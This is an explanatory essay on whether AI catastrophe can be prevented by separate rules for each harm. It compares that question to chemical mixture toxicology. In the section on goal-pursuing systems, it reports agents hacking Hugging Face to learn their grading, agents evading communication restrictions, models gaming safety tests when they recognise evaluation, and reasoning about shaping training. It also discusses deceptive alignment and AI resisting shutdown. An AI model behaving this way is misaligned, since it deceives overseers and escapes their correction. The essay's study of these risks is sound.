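# Can catastrophic AI risk be managed by regulating its component harms separately?

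## What would it mean to regulate AI's harms one at a time?

Much of the law that applies to the harms AI causes or threatens covers one kind at a time, with separate rules for monopolies, personal data and weapons. People who study AI's largest risks disagree about whether separate rules can be enough. Some hold that an AI disaster on the scale of human extinction would be made up of harms already visible today, so good rules against each harm would also prevent the disaster. Others reply that harms can accumulate or make one another worse while each stays within the law. Toxicologists have debated much the same question about chemicals for decades.

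A *component harm* is one kind of AI harm that can be named and regulated separately. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Bales (2025) discusses seven: cyberattacks, surveillance (including what AI can infer about people from their data), disinformation, weapons, accidents, falling wages and employment, and the concentration of wealth and power. The boundaries between harms are partly a matter of convenience. Bales points out that one could count Monday's disinformation and Tuesday's as separate harms, though nobody would gain by it. These boundaries matter to a regulator because a limit on a harm covers only what that harm is defined to include. One legislature might treat surveillance and disinformation as a single harm to democracy and set one limit on both, while another might write a separate statute for each.

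In this debate, *catastrophe* means human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Bales uses the word in roughly this way, following the philosopher Toby Ord, whose examples include a dystopian dictatorship that never ends. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most advanced AI models, sets a much lower threshold. It defines "catastrophic risk" by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from "a single incident", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). One airliner crash can kill more people than that. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the definition excludes harm that spreads over ten years and thousands of small events, however many people it hurts.

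*Component-wise regulation* means setting a separate rule or limit for each component harm, without limiting their total or testing them in combination. Two European Union rules work this way.

Competition law deals with concentrated power. Article 102 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016) prohibits companies from abusing a dominant market position, for example by charging unfair prices or holding back technical development at consumers' expense, but not dominance itself. European regulators already apply competition rules to AI. In June 2026 they ordered Meta to let rival AI chatbots back onto WhatsApp while they investigated whether it had shut competitors out unlawfully. The order runs until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, and Meta, which said it would appeal, faces fines of up to 10% of annual revenue if it disobeys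 (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Recital 71 gives the example of a website that refuses a loan application with no human involved. The exceptions are wide, and a company may still decide this way if a contract requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

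Both rules seem sensible, and each works independently. A bank can honour every request for human review while buying its credit model from a supplier that most of its competitors also use. The supplier can lawfully hold that position as long as it doesn't abuse it. Neither article requires anyone to consider these two facts together.

### Three claims in one phrase

The case for regulating AI's harms separately often relies on some version of the claim that "extreme risk reduces to existing harms". That phrase can mean at least three things, and people who agree on one may disagree on the others.

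It can be the claim that an AI catastrophe would consist of these harms and nothing else. On this view, a permanent worldwide dictatorship that ran on AI surveillance would be an extreme, irreversible case of concentrated power and lost privacy.

It can be a claim that these harms would cause the catastrophe, whatever the catastrophe itself consisted of. Suppose disinformation left governments unable to agree on a response to an engineered pandemic, and humanity died out. The deaths would be from disease, but disinformation would be part of the explanation. Bales leaves room for both readings by writing that interacting harms may "cause or constitute" a catastrophe. A catastrophe could also consist of one kind of harm without being caused by the form of it that regulators deal with now. If one AI system seized control of the world in a week, the result would be concentrated power, but the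 market power that competition authorities worry about today might have played no part in it.

A legislator needs a claim about rules, namely that no catastrophe will follow if each component harm stays under its own limit. Unlike the composition and causal claims, this one is about quantities. Someone who accepts those two claims knows what a catastrophe would be made of and where it would come from, but not how much of each harm it would take, or whether the amount needed of one harm depends on the amounts of the others.

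Suppose a bridge can bear 100 tonnes and the authorities admit no lorry heavier than 20. Six lorries of 18 tonnes each stop in a queue on the bridge, and it collapses under their combined 108 tonnes. The composition claim holds because the overload consisted entirely of lorries, and the causal claim holds because the lorries caused the collapse. But the rules claim is false, because the bridge collapsed even though every driver obeyed the limit.

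Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes a similar point with greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but together they change the climate. Kasirzadeh argues that AI could work the same way. No single application would pose an immediate threat to humanity's existence, but the combined effect of many applications on economies, politics and security could. Such examples show that the rules claim does not follow from the other two, but they don't show that it is false of AI. Showing that would require some knowledge of how much load a society can bear and how much each harm adds to it, and nobody has measured either.

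The rules claim does follow in one setting, where only the listed harms could cause a catastrophe and the authorities hold every one of them at zero. But real rules don't hold them at zero. Article 102 allows companies to be dominant and Article 22 allows some automated decisions, and it's hard to see how they could do otherwise without outlawing most large firms and most online lending. So a defender of separate rules has to argue that particular limits above zero are jointly low enough, which they might be. The bridge authorities could have made their rule safe by lowering the limit to 15 tonnes, provided that no more than six lorries fit on the span. But they would have had to find out how many lorries fit, which is a fact about the combination. Separate limits can be safe when whoever sets them takes the total into account, but the bridge example is a reason to doubt limits set by looking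 at one lorry.

Two other kinds of failure differ from this one. First, a company may ignore a limit and disaster may follow. The rules claim assumes that everyone complies, so the fault in that case may lie with enforcement rather than with the design of the rules. Second, a catastrophe might come from something that was never on the list. Kasirzadeh contrasts the gradual route with *decisive risk*, the risk of one abrupt catastrophe, typically caused by a very capable AI system. Anyone who thinks such an event is likely, and doesn't think today's harms would bring it about, will reject the causal claim before considering limits.

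### Why compare AI with chemicals?

Toxicologists have faced a measurable version of this problem. Regulators long licensed chemicals one at a time. Researchers worked out how much of a chemical did harm, and the authorities allowed exposures below that amount. But people take in many chemicals at once, through food, water, air and the things they handle, so regulators had to ask whether someone who stayed within every limit was safe. Martin, Scholze and colleagues (2020) note in *Ten years of research on synergisms and antagonisms in chemical mixtures* that critics increasingly doubt that assessing chemicals in isolation protects people well enough. They collected 1,220 mixture experiments from roughly a decade of research, including only those that used known chemicals in known amounts, with enough information about each one's toxicity to compare the mixture's expected and observed effects.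 No one can run such experiments on a society, so the toxicology results are worth learning from, but applying them to AI requires caution.

Toxicologists also have terms that would help in the argument about AI. They call a mixture's effect *additive* when it matches what they would predict from the ingredients if none of them altered what another does. *Synergy* is a larger effect than predicted, and *antagonism* is a smaller one. Both are forms of interaction, a word that Martin and colleagues use without implying anything about the mechanism. These terms don't describe how dangerous a mixture is, since an additive mixture can kill and a synergistic one can be harmless at the doses people encounter. Because synergy and antagonism are departures from a prediction, anyone who uses the words has to specify the prediction, and toxicologists have more than one formula for making it.

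### Two ways separate limits can fail

Separate limits can fail simply because harms add up. In the queue on the bridge, each lorry pressed down exactly as hard as it would have on an empty road. Suppose a government can cope with ten serious emergencies a year, and that AI-enabled cyberattacks, failures of AI systems in hospitals, and unrest over automation each produce four. Officials in charge of any one of the three would correctly report that the problem was manageable, but the government would still face twelve emergencies, even if no cyberattack made a hospital failure more likely.

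Separate rules can also fail when harms interact, so that one changes how much damage another does. Suppose one of the lorries is a tanker that leaks acid onto the cables. The bridge may now collapse under a load of 60 tonnes, and limiting the total to 100 would not protect it. Bales suggests a similar case for AI, in which people alienated by rising inequality might be more susceptible to disinformation. If so, the same volume of false stories does more damage in a more unequal society, and a limit set for a more equal one would be too lenient.

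In an extreme case from toxicology, a substance does not produce the harmful effect by itself but strengthens another substance that does. Martin and colleagues give the example of piperonyl butoxide, which makes pyrethroid pesticides more toxic to insects. A researcher who tested such a substance alone for that effect would find no reason to restrict it. A possible counterpart among AI harms would be one that seems too mild to regulate and matters only because it makes other harms worse.

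One harm can also push another past its limit. Bales raises the possibility that disinformation could make it harder for existing institutions to use measures such as anti-monopoly policy to stop power from concentrating. Strictly speaking, this doesn't contradict the rules claim, since one of the harms is no longer within its limit. In practice, though, a regulator cannot assume that one rule will be followed while another harm is weakening the people who enforce it.

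Interactions between harms can also reduce risk. A dramatic AI accident might frighten governments into careful regulation, which would reduce other harms. Bales mentions this case but sets it aside to concentrate on how things could go badly wrong. That seems fair in a study of worst cases, but a regulator estimating the combined risk would have to count the helpful interactions as well as the harmful ones.

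Accumulation and interaction are easy to confuse, partly because people draw the line between them in different places. Bales speaks of interaction when harms together do much more damage than the sum of what each would have done in isolation. By that definition the six lorries interacted, because each alone would have done no damage, yet together they destroyed the bridge. A toxicologist who added up the loads instead of the damage would call the outcome additive, because no lorry made any other lorry heavier. Neither usage is wrong, so two people could agree on every fact about an AI disaster and still disagree about whether its causes "interacted". Kasirzadeh's term *accumulative risk* can also mislead. It means the risk that smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes collapse, and it covers disruptions that amplify one another as well as ones that only add up.

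For making rules, it is more useful to treat the harms as adding up than as interacting, because the remedies differ. Kasirzadeh warns of a "risk fragmentation problem", in which separate frameworks for different AI risks let those risks build up unnoticed. If the harms only add up, a regulator can limit the total, or tighten every separate limit enough to leave room for the other harms. Either approach requires a common scale on which to add the harms. If the harms interact, the regulator also has to find out which ones worsen which, and by roughly how much.

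## Is extreme AI risk anything more than the harms we already see?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than a hundred AI professors signed it, as did executives of AI companies. Other researchers objected the same day that AI was already doing harm that needed attention sooner. Three and a half years later, people still disagree about what an AI catastrophe would consist of, and therefore about whether regulating each visible harm would also address the risk of catastrophe.

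### Present harms first

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) were among the objectors. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, they accepted that some future AI system might escape control and wipe out humanity, but thought other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. Their main argument was that a "rogue human" with AI's help is likely to cause the same damage before a rogue AI system could. They also thought that the greatest dangers of past technologies came from people who used them to gather wealth and power, and that rules against hypothetical rogue systems would strengthen the companies whose leaders had signed the statement.

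In 2023 Lazar and colleagues put a dilemma to the signatories. If they believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should be shutting down data centres. If they thought the danger depended on some unpredictable breakthrough, they should give priority to the harms happening now. Lazar and colleagues could assume then that most signatories held the second view, but that assumption is less safe today. Newport (2026) reports in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that several Anthropic employees said online in September 2026 that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport replies that the companies have no idea how to build a superintelligent system, one too capable for people to control. If he is right, there may be little to regulate except present harms. Those harms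 could still add up to a catastrophe, so his forecast would not show that regulating each one separately is enough.

Lazar and colleagues make only a modest reduction claim. They say that the harms people fear from rogue AI can also come about through human action, which is close to the composition claim, and that institutions built for today's risks could also prepare us for new ones. They don't say that limiting today's harms would be enough, and they call for precautions against risks that have not yet appeared.

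*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) suggests that "by examining what's more probable, we may very well prevent the improbable". It starts from the ways one species has driven another to extinction: competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment. Richards and colleagues argue that an AI system would have reason to compete with us only if it no longer needed us, and at present it needs people to mine metals, build chip factories and run power stations. It could hunt us only if it had autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction, which would be dangerous however clever the system was. Its effect on the climate depends on data centres that people decide to build. They describe these as checkpoints, where people would notice the danger and could intervene. A superintelligent system might persuade people to do such things for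 it, but they answer that the best defence against this is to work on the scams and false information we already face.

This supports the causal claim and partly supports the rules claim. If every route to extinction includes a step that people can see and stop, the AI system's goals hardly matter. But that helps only if someone has a reason to stop it. Automating a mine or a port is profitable and usually legal, so an economy could stop needing people without anyone exceeding a limit.

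Richards and colleagues point out that intelligence does not decide which species survive. When plants diversified in the Late Devonian, they changed the atmosphere, and this probably contributed to a mass extinction of three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. Their example is a good counterexample to the claim that a more intelligent species always destroys a less intelligent one, but it is a problem for an argument about checkpoints, because the damage came from gradual growth and no single plant did anything alarming.

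Narayanan has since developed a fuller theory with Sayash Kapoor, also a computer scientist, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread slowly through work where mistakes have serious consequences, with people still in control of it. They later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

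An AI model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from fraud, because only the attacker knows the whole plan. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rely mainly on mail filters, browser warnings and staff training, which work regardless of who or what wrote the message. They expect secure infrastructure to protect similarly against an AI system acting on its own, since it would have to get past the same defences as a human attacker. On this view, a regulator could prepare for a rogue system without being convinced that one will emerge.

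Kapoor and Narayanan don't think today's harms would make up a catastrophe, however. They consider inequality, mass surveillance, concentrated power and the loss of social trust more important than the catastrophic risks, but "unlikely to be existential". That amounts to rejecting the composition claim, and their view is closer to the rules claim. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they argue that the best approach to AI safety is to identify specific risks, such as cyberattacks, bioweapons and military AI, and to invest in defences against each. Taken alone, that would mean dealing with dangers one at a time. But in the 2025 essay they also want governments to protect the free press and labour markets, develop early-warning systems and hire technical experts, so that societies can absorb shocks nobody predicted. None of those measures limits a particular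 harm, so even this carefully developed case for handling risks separately relies on more general measures.

Other recent critics focus mostly on who benefits from talk of superintelligence. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes technology leaders who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that such language distorts people's understanding and misdirects public concern. Neither argument depends on any of the three reduction claims, because a danger can be real even if companies profit from talking about it.

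Richards and colleagues argue that a government afraid of an uncontrollable system might restrict the open release of AI models, which could make it harder to promote transparency or prevent monopolies. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if only a few companies may build powerful models, many products will depend on the same model and share its flaws. If they are right, rules against different dangers can undermine one another, which is a reason to consider the rules together.

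### Familiar harms, accumulated over decades

Kasirzadeh agrees that visible harms deserve attention now, partly because she thinks they could themselves end in catastrophe. Her hypothesis of accumulative risk is that society could weaken until some trigger brings it down. She offers this as an addition to decisive risk, and does not deny that an abrupt takeover could happen.

In a decisive catastrophe, as Kasirzadeh describes it, the source is one superintelligent system. It can reach almost every part of the economy, and each resource it acquires makes it better at acquiring more. In an accumulative catastrophe, the sources are many less powerful AI systems, each of which disturbs only some institutions. But the disturbances overlap, and as they build up, society loses its ability to correct itself. For example, a government may respond to resistance against surveillance by watching its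 citizens more closely, which weakens democratic institutions.

Kasirzadeh's main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, AI assistants and connected household devices are everywhere, and each of these harms has been growing for years. Personalised propaganda and faked evidence have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack smart refrigerators and mirrors, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids. Small private laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. People censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into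 an American-led bloc and a Chinese one.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts disrupt essential services and crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable. Protests and riots follow, and order is harder to restore because years of disinformation have left people divided and distrustful. Errors in AI systems that were minor in calm conditions now spread through healthcare and communication networks. Governments busy with their own crises cannot organise a joint response, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

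A thought experiment can show that a route is imaginable, but not how likely it is. This one is also weaker evidence against separate rules than it seems. Most countries already outlaw attacks on power grids and home-made pathogens, and no sensible limit would allow 40% of jobs to vanish without replacement, so a defender of separate rules could reply that the scenario describes a world where those rules failed or never existed. The trigger is also a poor illustration of Kasirzadeh's theory, in which a modest disturbance could topple a sufficiently weakened society, because an attack on three continents would be a disaster even in a healthy one.

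The first of two objections she considers is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity survived, so a collapse need not be an existential catastrophe. She replies that no earlier civilisation was so interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. This explains why a collapse might spread everywhere, but not why it would be permanent, and most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. Perhaps she needs to argue that a worldwide collapse would leave no undamaged neighbours to help with rebuilding, but she doesn't go that far. She also mentions a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which accumulated harms lead to a lesser disaster, and this version is easier to defend.

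The second objection is that nobody could track so many small effects, so the model would be useless for managing risk. Kasirzadeh calls the complexity an advantage, because people could use a model that includes the connections between harms to work out which thresholds and warning signs to monitor. That would be true of a finished model, but she sets no thresholds, and she lists as open problems how to tell when a disruption has become critical and how to calculate the way small risks combine. Until someone solves these problems, a regulator could read almost any bad news as a step towards collapse. The hypothesis could still be true, since small harms could bring a society close to collapse even if nobody can calculate their combined effect.

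The philosopher Vredenburgh offers a better-documented parallel. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, she compares accumulative risk, which she calls "aggregative", to a financial crisis, which no single powerful bank causes. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from others, so there were no failures to prompt stricter rules. Once reserves fell past a certain point, the system could no longer absorb shocks it would once have survived.

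Vredenburgh is responding to the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who describe several ways humanity might survive powerful AI. In one, a technical limit stops AI from becoming capable enough to destroy us. Vredenburgh replies that accumulative risk would remain, because it comes from how widely people use AI. In another, an accident frightens governments into banning dangerous systems. She finds this less convincing for accumulative risk, because a society that absorbs every shock until it breaks may never have such an accident.

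Vredenburgh also raises a problem for any regulator that assesses one thing at a time. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, decision-makers should not choose a policy that is likely enough to cause very serious harm. A regulator that applies this to one AI system at a time will probably permit nearly all of them, since each adds very little risk and brings real benefits. If it considers all of those decisions together, it may conclude that caution is needed. The principle doesn't specify which approach to take, so an agency could apply it faithfully to every product and still approve a set of products that is dangerous as a whole. She notes that the same problem can arise with decisive risk, because each slightly more advanced system may add only a little to the chance of extinction.

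### Systems that pursue goals of their own

Some researchers think the worst danger from AI is not among the harms we already see. Kasirzadeh presents their argument through the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that an AI system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a very capable system could have almost any goal. He also argues that almost any goal would give the system reason to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off. In his best-known example, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone to protect itself and to use their bodies as material.

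Limits on existing harms work best when harm rises gradually and someone can measure it. They would do little about an AI system that hid its aims to avoid being corrected, which researchers call *deceptive alignment*. Such a system would have reason to behave well for as long as people could correct it, so every measure of harm might look fine until they no longer could. Meanwhile, its developer could fully comply with competition and data protection law. Penalties wouldn't help either if nobody remained to impose them. In that case, rules for existing harms would not be enough to prevent a catastrophe, whatever it consisted of.

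Present harms and a takeover might still share causes. Brauner and Chan, who helped draft the 2023 statement, name two in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023): developers can't make AI systems reliably behave as they intend, and competition pushes companies to release them without enough safety checks. In their example, a health system's algorithm was supposed to allocate care according to need but used healthcare costs as a stand-in. Less had been spent on Black patients in the past, so the algorithm discriminated against them. A regulator could fix that by requiring a better measure of need, but developers still wouldn't know how to make a more powerful system do what they want. Shared causes therefore give only limited support to regulating each harm separately, because a rule that limits one danger could leave the other untouched. Independent audits of AI companies, which Brauner and Chan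 recommend, might reduce both.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from an AI system that acts against its developer's or user's intent a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. But research can also reveal that a danger is real. Their stronger argument is that organisations would discover such behaviour long before they trusted a system with anything important. If a robot broke traffic laws because someone had told it to fetch paperclips quickly, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

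The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that companies are so careful. It cites a major website that released an untested update of its chatbot, which then called itself "MechaHitler". The example is weaker evidence of how companies would deploy AI where the stakes are higher, such as in running a power station. But Kapoor and Narayanan have since admitted they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions to control their systems.

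Kapoor and Narayanan wrote this after a series of incidents in 2026. In the most prominent, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, got access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. Other OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions, and attacked a software repository. These systems were acting outside their developer's control during testing, a stage to which Kapoor and Narayanan say they had paid too little attention.

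The two also see the Hugging Face attack as support for their older view. They argue that known control methods would have prevented it, and that the agents were bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm when the public found out. If dangerous behaviour keeps appearing in small, visible forms first, regulators can tighten the rules after each incident, which they can't do if the danger stays hidden until the end. Much of the disagreement about takeover is therefore about whether AI systems will become able, and inclined, to hide what they are doing.

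Evidence on this question is limited so far. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), published in October by the safety organisation Apollo Research, examined transcripts from standard tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model. It reports that the model occasionally considered, without any prompting, how its actions might influence training and so shape future models. In some cases the model reasoned that a misaligned action now could make similar actions more likely later. A model would need this kind of reasoning to fake good behaviour during training and keep its real goals for afterwards.

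However, GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman guess that the reasoning grew out of the model's attempts during training to work out what would earn a reward. They also say researchers need to study such behaviour throughout training, when it is most worrying, and not only in the finished model. So the report is evidence of one ability that deceptive alignment requires, but not of a harmful goal.

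Regulators who rely on tests have a more immediate problem, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost never doing so to nearly matching American ones within a few months. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a test environment that tempted it to cheat. It took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference with Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). peralice calls these results, from a couple of days' work, very tentative, and cheating on a task is very different from seizing power. Still, if models behave better when they know they are in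 a test, regulators will underestimate ordinary harms as well as the risk of takeover.

People also disagree about how much time regulators would have. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes people who expect *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems, within a few years. They think this will quickly produce superintelligence and then transform the world. As Williams points out, each forecast combines a direction with a speed, so someone could accept the direction and still expect time to correct mistakes.

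Narayanan takes the possibility seriously too. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he wrote that his framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. In a note that September, he wrote that people could lose control if AI improved itself in a fully closed loop, and that this loop was arguably a better target for regulation than "harm thresholds". That is a significant concession from someone who prefers to address specific risks. A closed loop isn't a harm in itself, so a government that restricted it would be regulating a process before it had hurt anyone.

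### What each side expects from separate rules

If a government set a sensible limit on every component harm and everyone complied, Richards and colleagues would expect a catastrophe to become less likely, because people would be dealing with manipulation, dangerous weapons and badly designed systems long before a superintelligent system could exploit them. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect much the same, as long as the rules included strong defences and AI kept improving without a sudden jump.

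If Kasirzadeh is right, the results would be harder to interpret. Separate rules would at least delay a catastrophe, because each would slow the accumulation of harm. But every agency could report that its own problem was under control while society became less able to cope. One sign of this would be that crises affecting several sectors at once, such as a blackout that also disrupted hospitals and financial markets, were repeatedly worse than any agency would have expected from its own figures.

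People who fear a takeover would also expect the rules to reduce fraud and surveillance, and better cybersecurity might slow down a system that was trying to escape. But whether anyone builds such a system depends largely on how companies train AI. Limits on disinformation or market power don't govern that, so a takeover could happen even if every company complied with them.

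## Can harms that are each within limits add up to a catastrophe?

If tolerable harms can accumulate into a catastrophe, a regulator needs to know the combined effect of the amounts it permits. Toxicologists have two formulas for calculating this for chemicals. Both assume that the substances don't interact, so any harm they predict from a mixture of permitted doses comes from accumulation alone.

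### Adding doses and combining chances

One formula, *dose addition* (or concentration addition), goes back to a 1926 paper by Loewe and Muischnek. They assumed that all the chemicals in a mixture act on the same target in the body, so that each is like a weaker or stronger dilution of the others. Cedergreen (2014) explains their reasoning in *Quantifying Synergy*.

Suppose weedkiller A halves the growth of a water plant at 10 milligrams per litre, and weedkiller B does so at 40. If B behaves like A diluted fourfold, 20 milligrams of B have the same effect as 5 milligrams of A. A litre containing 5 milligrams of A and 20 of B therefore halves growth, as 10 milligrams of A would, even though each weedkiller is at half the concentration it would need by itself.

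The same reasoning works for any number of substances. Let $c_i$ be the concentration of substance $i$ in the mixture, and let $EC_{x,i}$ be the concentration at which that substance alone produces an effect of size $x$, such as a halving of growth. The mixture produces the same effect when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{c_i}{EC_{x,i}} = 1$$

The mixture is synergistic if the effect appears while the sum is still below 1, and antagonistic if it appears only after the sum rises above 1. Rodea-Palomares, González-Pleiter and colleagues (2015) point out in *Additivity and Interactions in Ecotoxicity of Pollutant Mixtures* that under this formula a substance can contribute even when its own concentration is too low to have an effect. A hundred substances, each at a hundredth of the concentration at which it alone would halve the plant's growth, would together halve it.

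The other formula comes from Bliss, who in 1939 was studying poisons that seemed to kill in unrelated ways. His *endpoint*, the final harm being measured, was death, and he treated death from each poison as a separate chance event. If one poison kills 10% of insects and another kills 20%, then 90% survive the first and 80% of those survive the second. That leaves 72% alive and 28% dead. This model is *independent action*. With $E_i$ for the share that substance $i$ would kill by itself, the combined effect is

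$$E_{\text{mix}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - E_i)$$

Ten poisons that each kill 20% of insects would together kill about 89%, not 200%, because each poison can only kill insects that the others haven't killed.

The formulas can give very different results when the effect of a substance rises steeply with its dose. Suppose a mixture contains eight equally potent substances, each at a dose that would harm 1% of animals on its own. Independent action predicts that the mixture harms 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. Dose addition treats the mixture as one substance at eight times the dose. If doubling a small dose roughly quadruples the harm, dose addition predicts that the mixture harms about 39% of the animals (assuming the curve $d^2/(1+d^2)$, where $d$ is the dose divided by the dose that harms half the animals). If harm is proportional to dose, dose addition predicts 8%, almost the same as independent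 action.

*Risk Assessment of Chemical Mixtures in Foods* (González Combarros, González-García and colleagues, 2026) reports that in practice the two models' predictions often converge at low effect levels. Cedergreen adds that dose addition tends to predict slightly larger effects and needs less data, so it is the usual choice for assessing risk. But the eight-substance example shows that the models' predictions can differ greatly even when each substance has very little effect.

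### Eight chemicals below their no-effect levels

Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002) tested both models at low doses in *Something from "nothing"*. They chose eight chemicals that weakly imitate the hormone oestrogen, including parabens (used as preservatives), bisphenol A (used in plastics) and genistein (found in soya). They tested the chemicals on yeast with an added human oestrogen receptor, the protein through which the hormone acts on a cell. The yeast gives a measurable signal when a chemical activates the receptor.

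For each chemical they knew the *no-effect level*, the highest tested dose at which an experiment detects no effect, and the concentration that would produce 1% of the effect. They mixed the eight in proportion to their potency, so that no single chemical could account for most of the result. When every chemical was at half its no-effect level, the yeast responded at up to 40% of its maximum. Dose addition predicted the results very well. Independent action and simply adding up the eight separate effects both clearly underestimated them.

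Chemicals can cause harm together even when each is at its no-effect level, because that level depends on what an experiment can detect. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (2022) explains that weak studies, such as those with few animals or insensitive methods, tend to produce higher no-effect levels than strong ones. Suppose a researcher gives a chemical to 20 animals and compares them with 20 untreated ones, none of which falls ill. By a standard statistical test, the difference would be significant only if at least five of the treated animals fell ill. A dose that makes one animal in ten ill would therefore pass as having no effect about 96% of the time. Ten chemicals at such doses would make about 65% of animals ill, even if each chemical acted independently of the others.

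Under independent action, chemicals that each harm nobody also harm nobody together, because each one multiplies the number of survivors by 1. Rodea-Palomares and colleagues write that a component below its no-effect level does not contribute under this model, but that holds only if its true effect at that dose is zero. Under dose addition, chemicals can cause harm together even if each truly has no effect alone. For example, if eight equally potent chemicals each become harmful only at 10 units, a mixture with 5 units of each has a combined dose of 40 units, well into the harmful range.

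Many toxicologists believe that substances have true thresholds, doses below which they do no harm. *Basic concepts of mixture toxicity and relevance for risk evaluation and regulation* (2023) argues that organisms break down, excrete or inactivate most harmful substances, so that below a certain dose hardly any of the substance acts on its target. The main exceptions are carcinogens that damage DNA directly, for which a safe dose may be very low and hard to establish. Even if this is right, a mixture isn't necessarily safe when each ingredient is below its threshold, since several ingredients might act on the same target.

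Yeast cells have no liver or kidneys to break down or excrete a chemical, so the 2002 result needed checking in animals. Brian and colleagues tested it in minnows in *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish to a Mixture* (2005). They measured how much of each of five oestrogenic chemicals made the fish produce a yolk protein. More than a year later, they exposed fish to all five together. Dose addition, calculated from the earlier measurements, closely predicted the response, and the mixture had an effect at concentrations where none of the chemicals had one alone.

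The Environmental Defense Fund's *Anti-androgenic chemicals as a class of related substances with cumulative toxicological effects* (2022) describes an experiment with 15 chemicals that interfere with male hormones, each below its no-effect level. The researchers saw all six of the harms they were looking for, even after diluting the mixture by half, and still saw one after a 15-fold dilution. The Fund campaigns for stricter chemical rules, but the result agrees with the oestrogen experiments.

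*Synergistic Disruption of External Male Sex Organ Development by a Mixture* (2009) reports a test of whether chemicals' doses add up when their mechanisms differ. The researchers combined four chemicals that disrupt male development in rats, at doses that had caused no detectable nipple retention, one sign of that disruption. The mixture altered another sign, the distance between the anus and the genitals. It didn't noticeably increase the rate of malformations, though the researchers thought that might be because malformations are a less sensitive measure. They concluded that regulators should consider chemicals with a common outcome together, whatever the mechanism. The title describes some of the effects as synergistic, but synergy is fairly rare across mixture experiments, and the yeast and minnow results can be explained without it.

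### Ten exposures at 30% of the limit

Regulators seldom have the full dose-response data for every chemical a person encounters, but they usually have limits. They can use these to calculate a *hazard index*, by dividing each exposure by the limit for that substance and adding up the results:

$$HI = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\text{exposure}_i}{\text{limit}_i}$$

Suppose someone takes in ten substances that can all damage the liver, each at 30% of its limit. Each exposure is well within its limit, but the hazard index, which adds up the exposures as fractions of their limits, is 10 × 0.3 = 3. According to *Evaluation of the Interaction-Based Hazard Index Formula Using Data on Four Trihalomethanes* (2024), the US Environmental Protection Agency interprets an index of 1 or less as suggesting no significant health concern, while a higher one may call for further investigation or controls.

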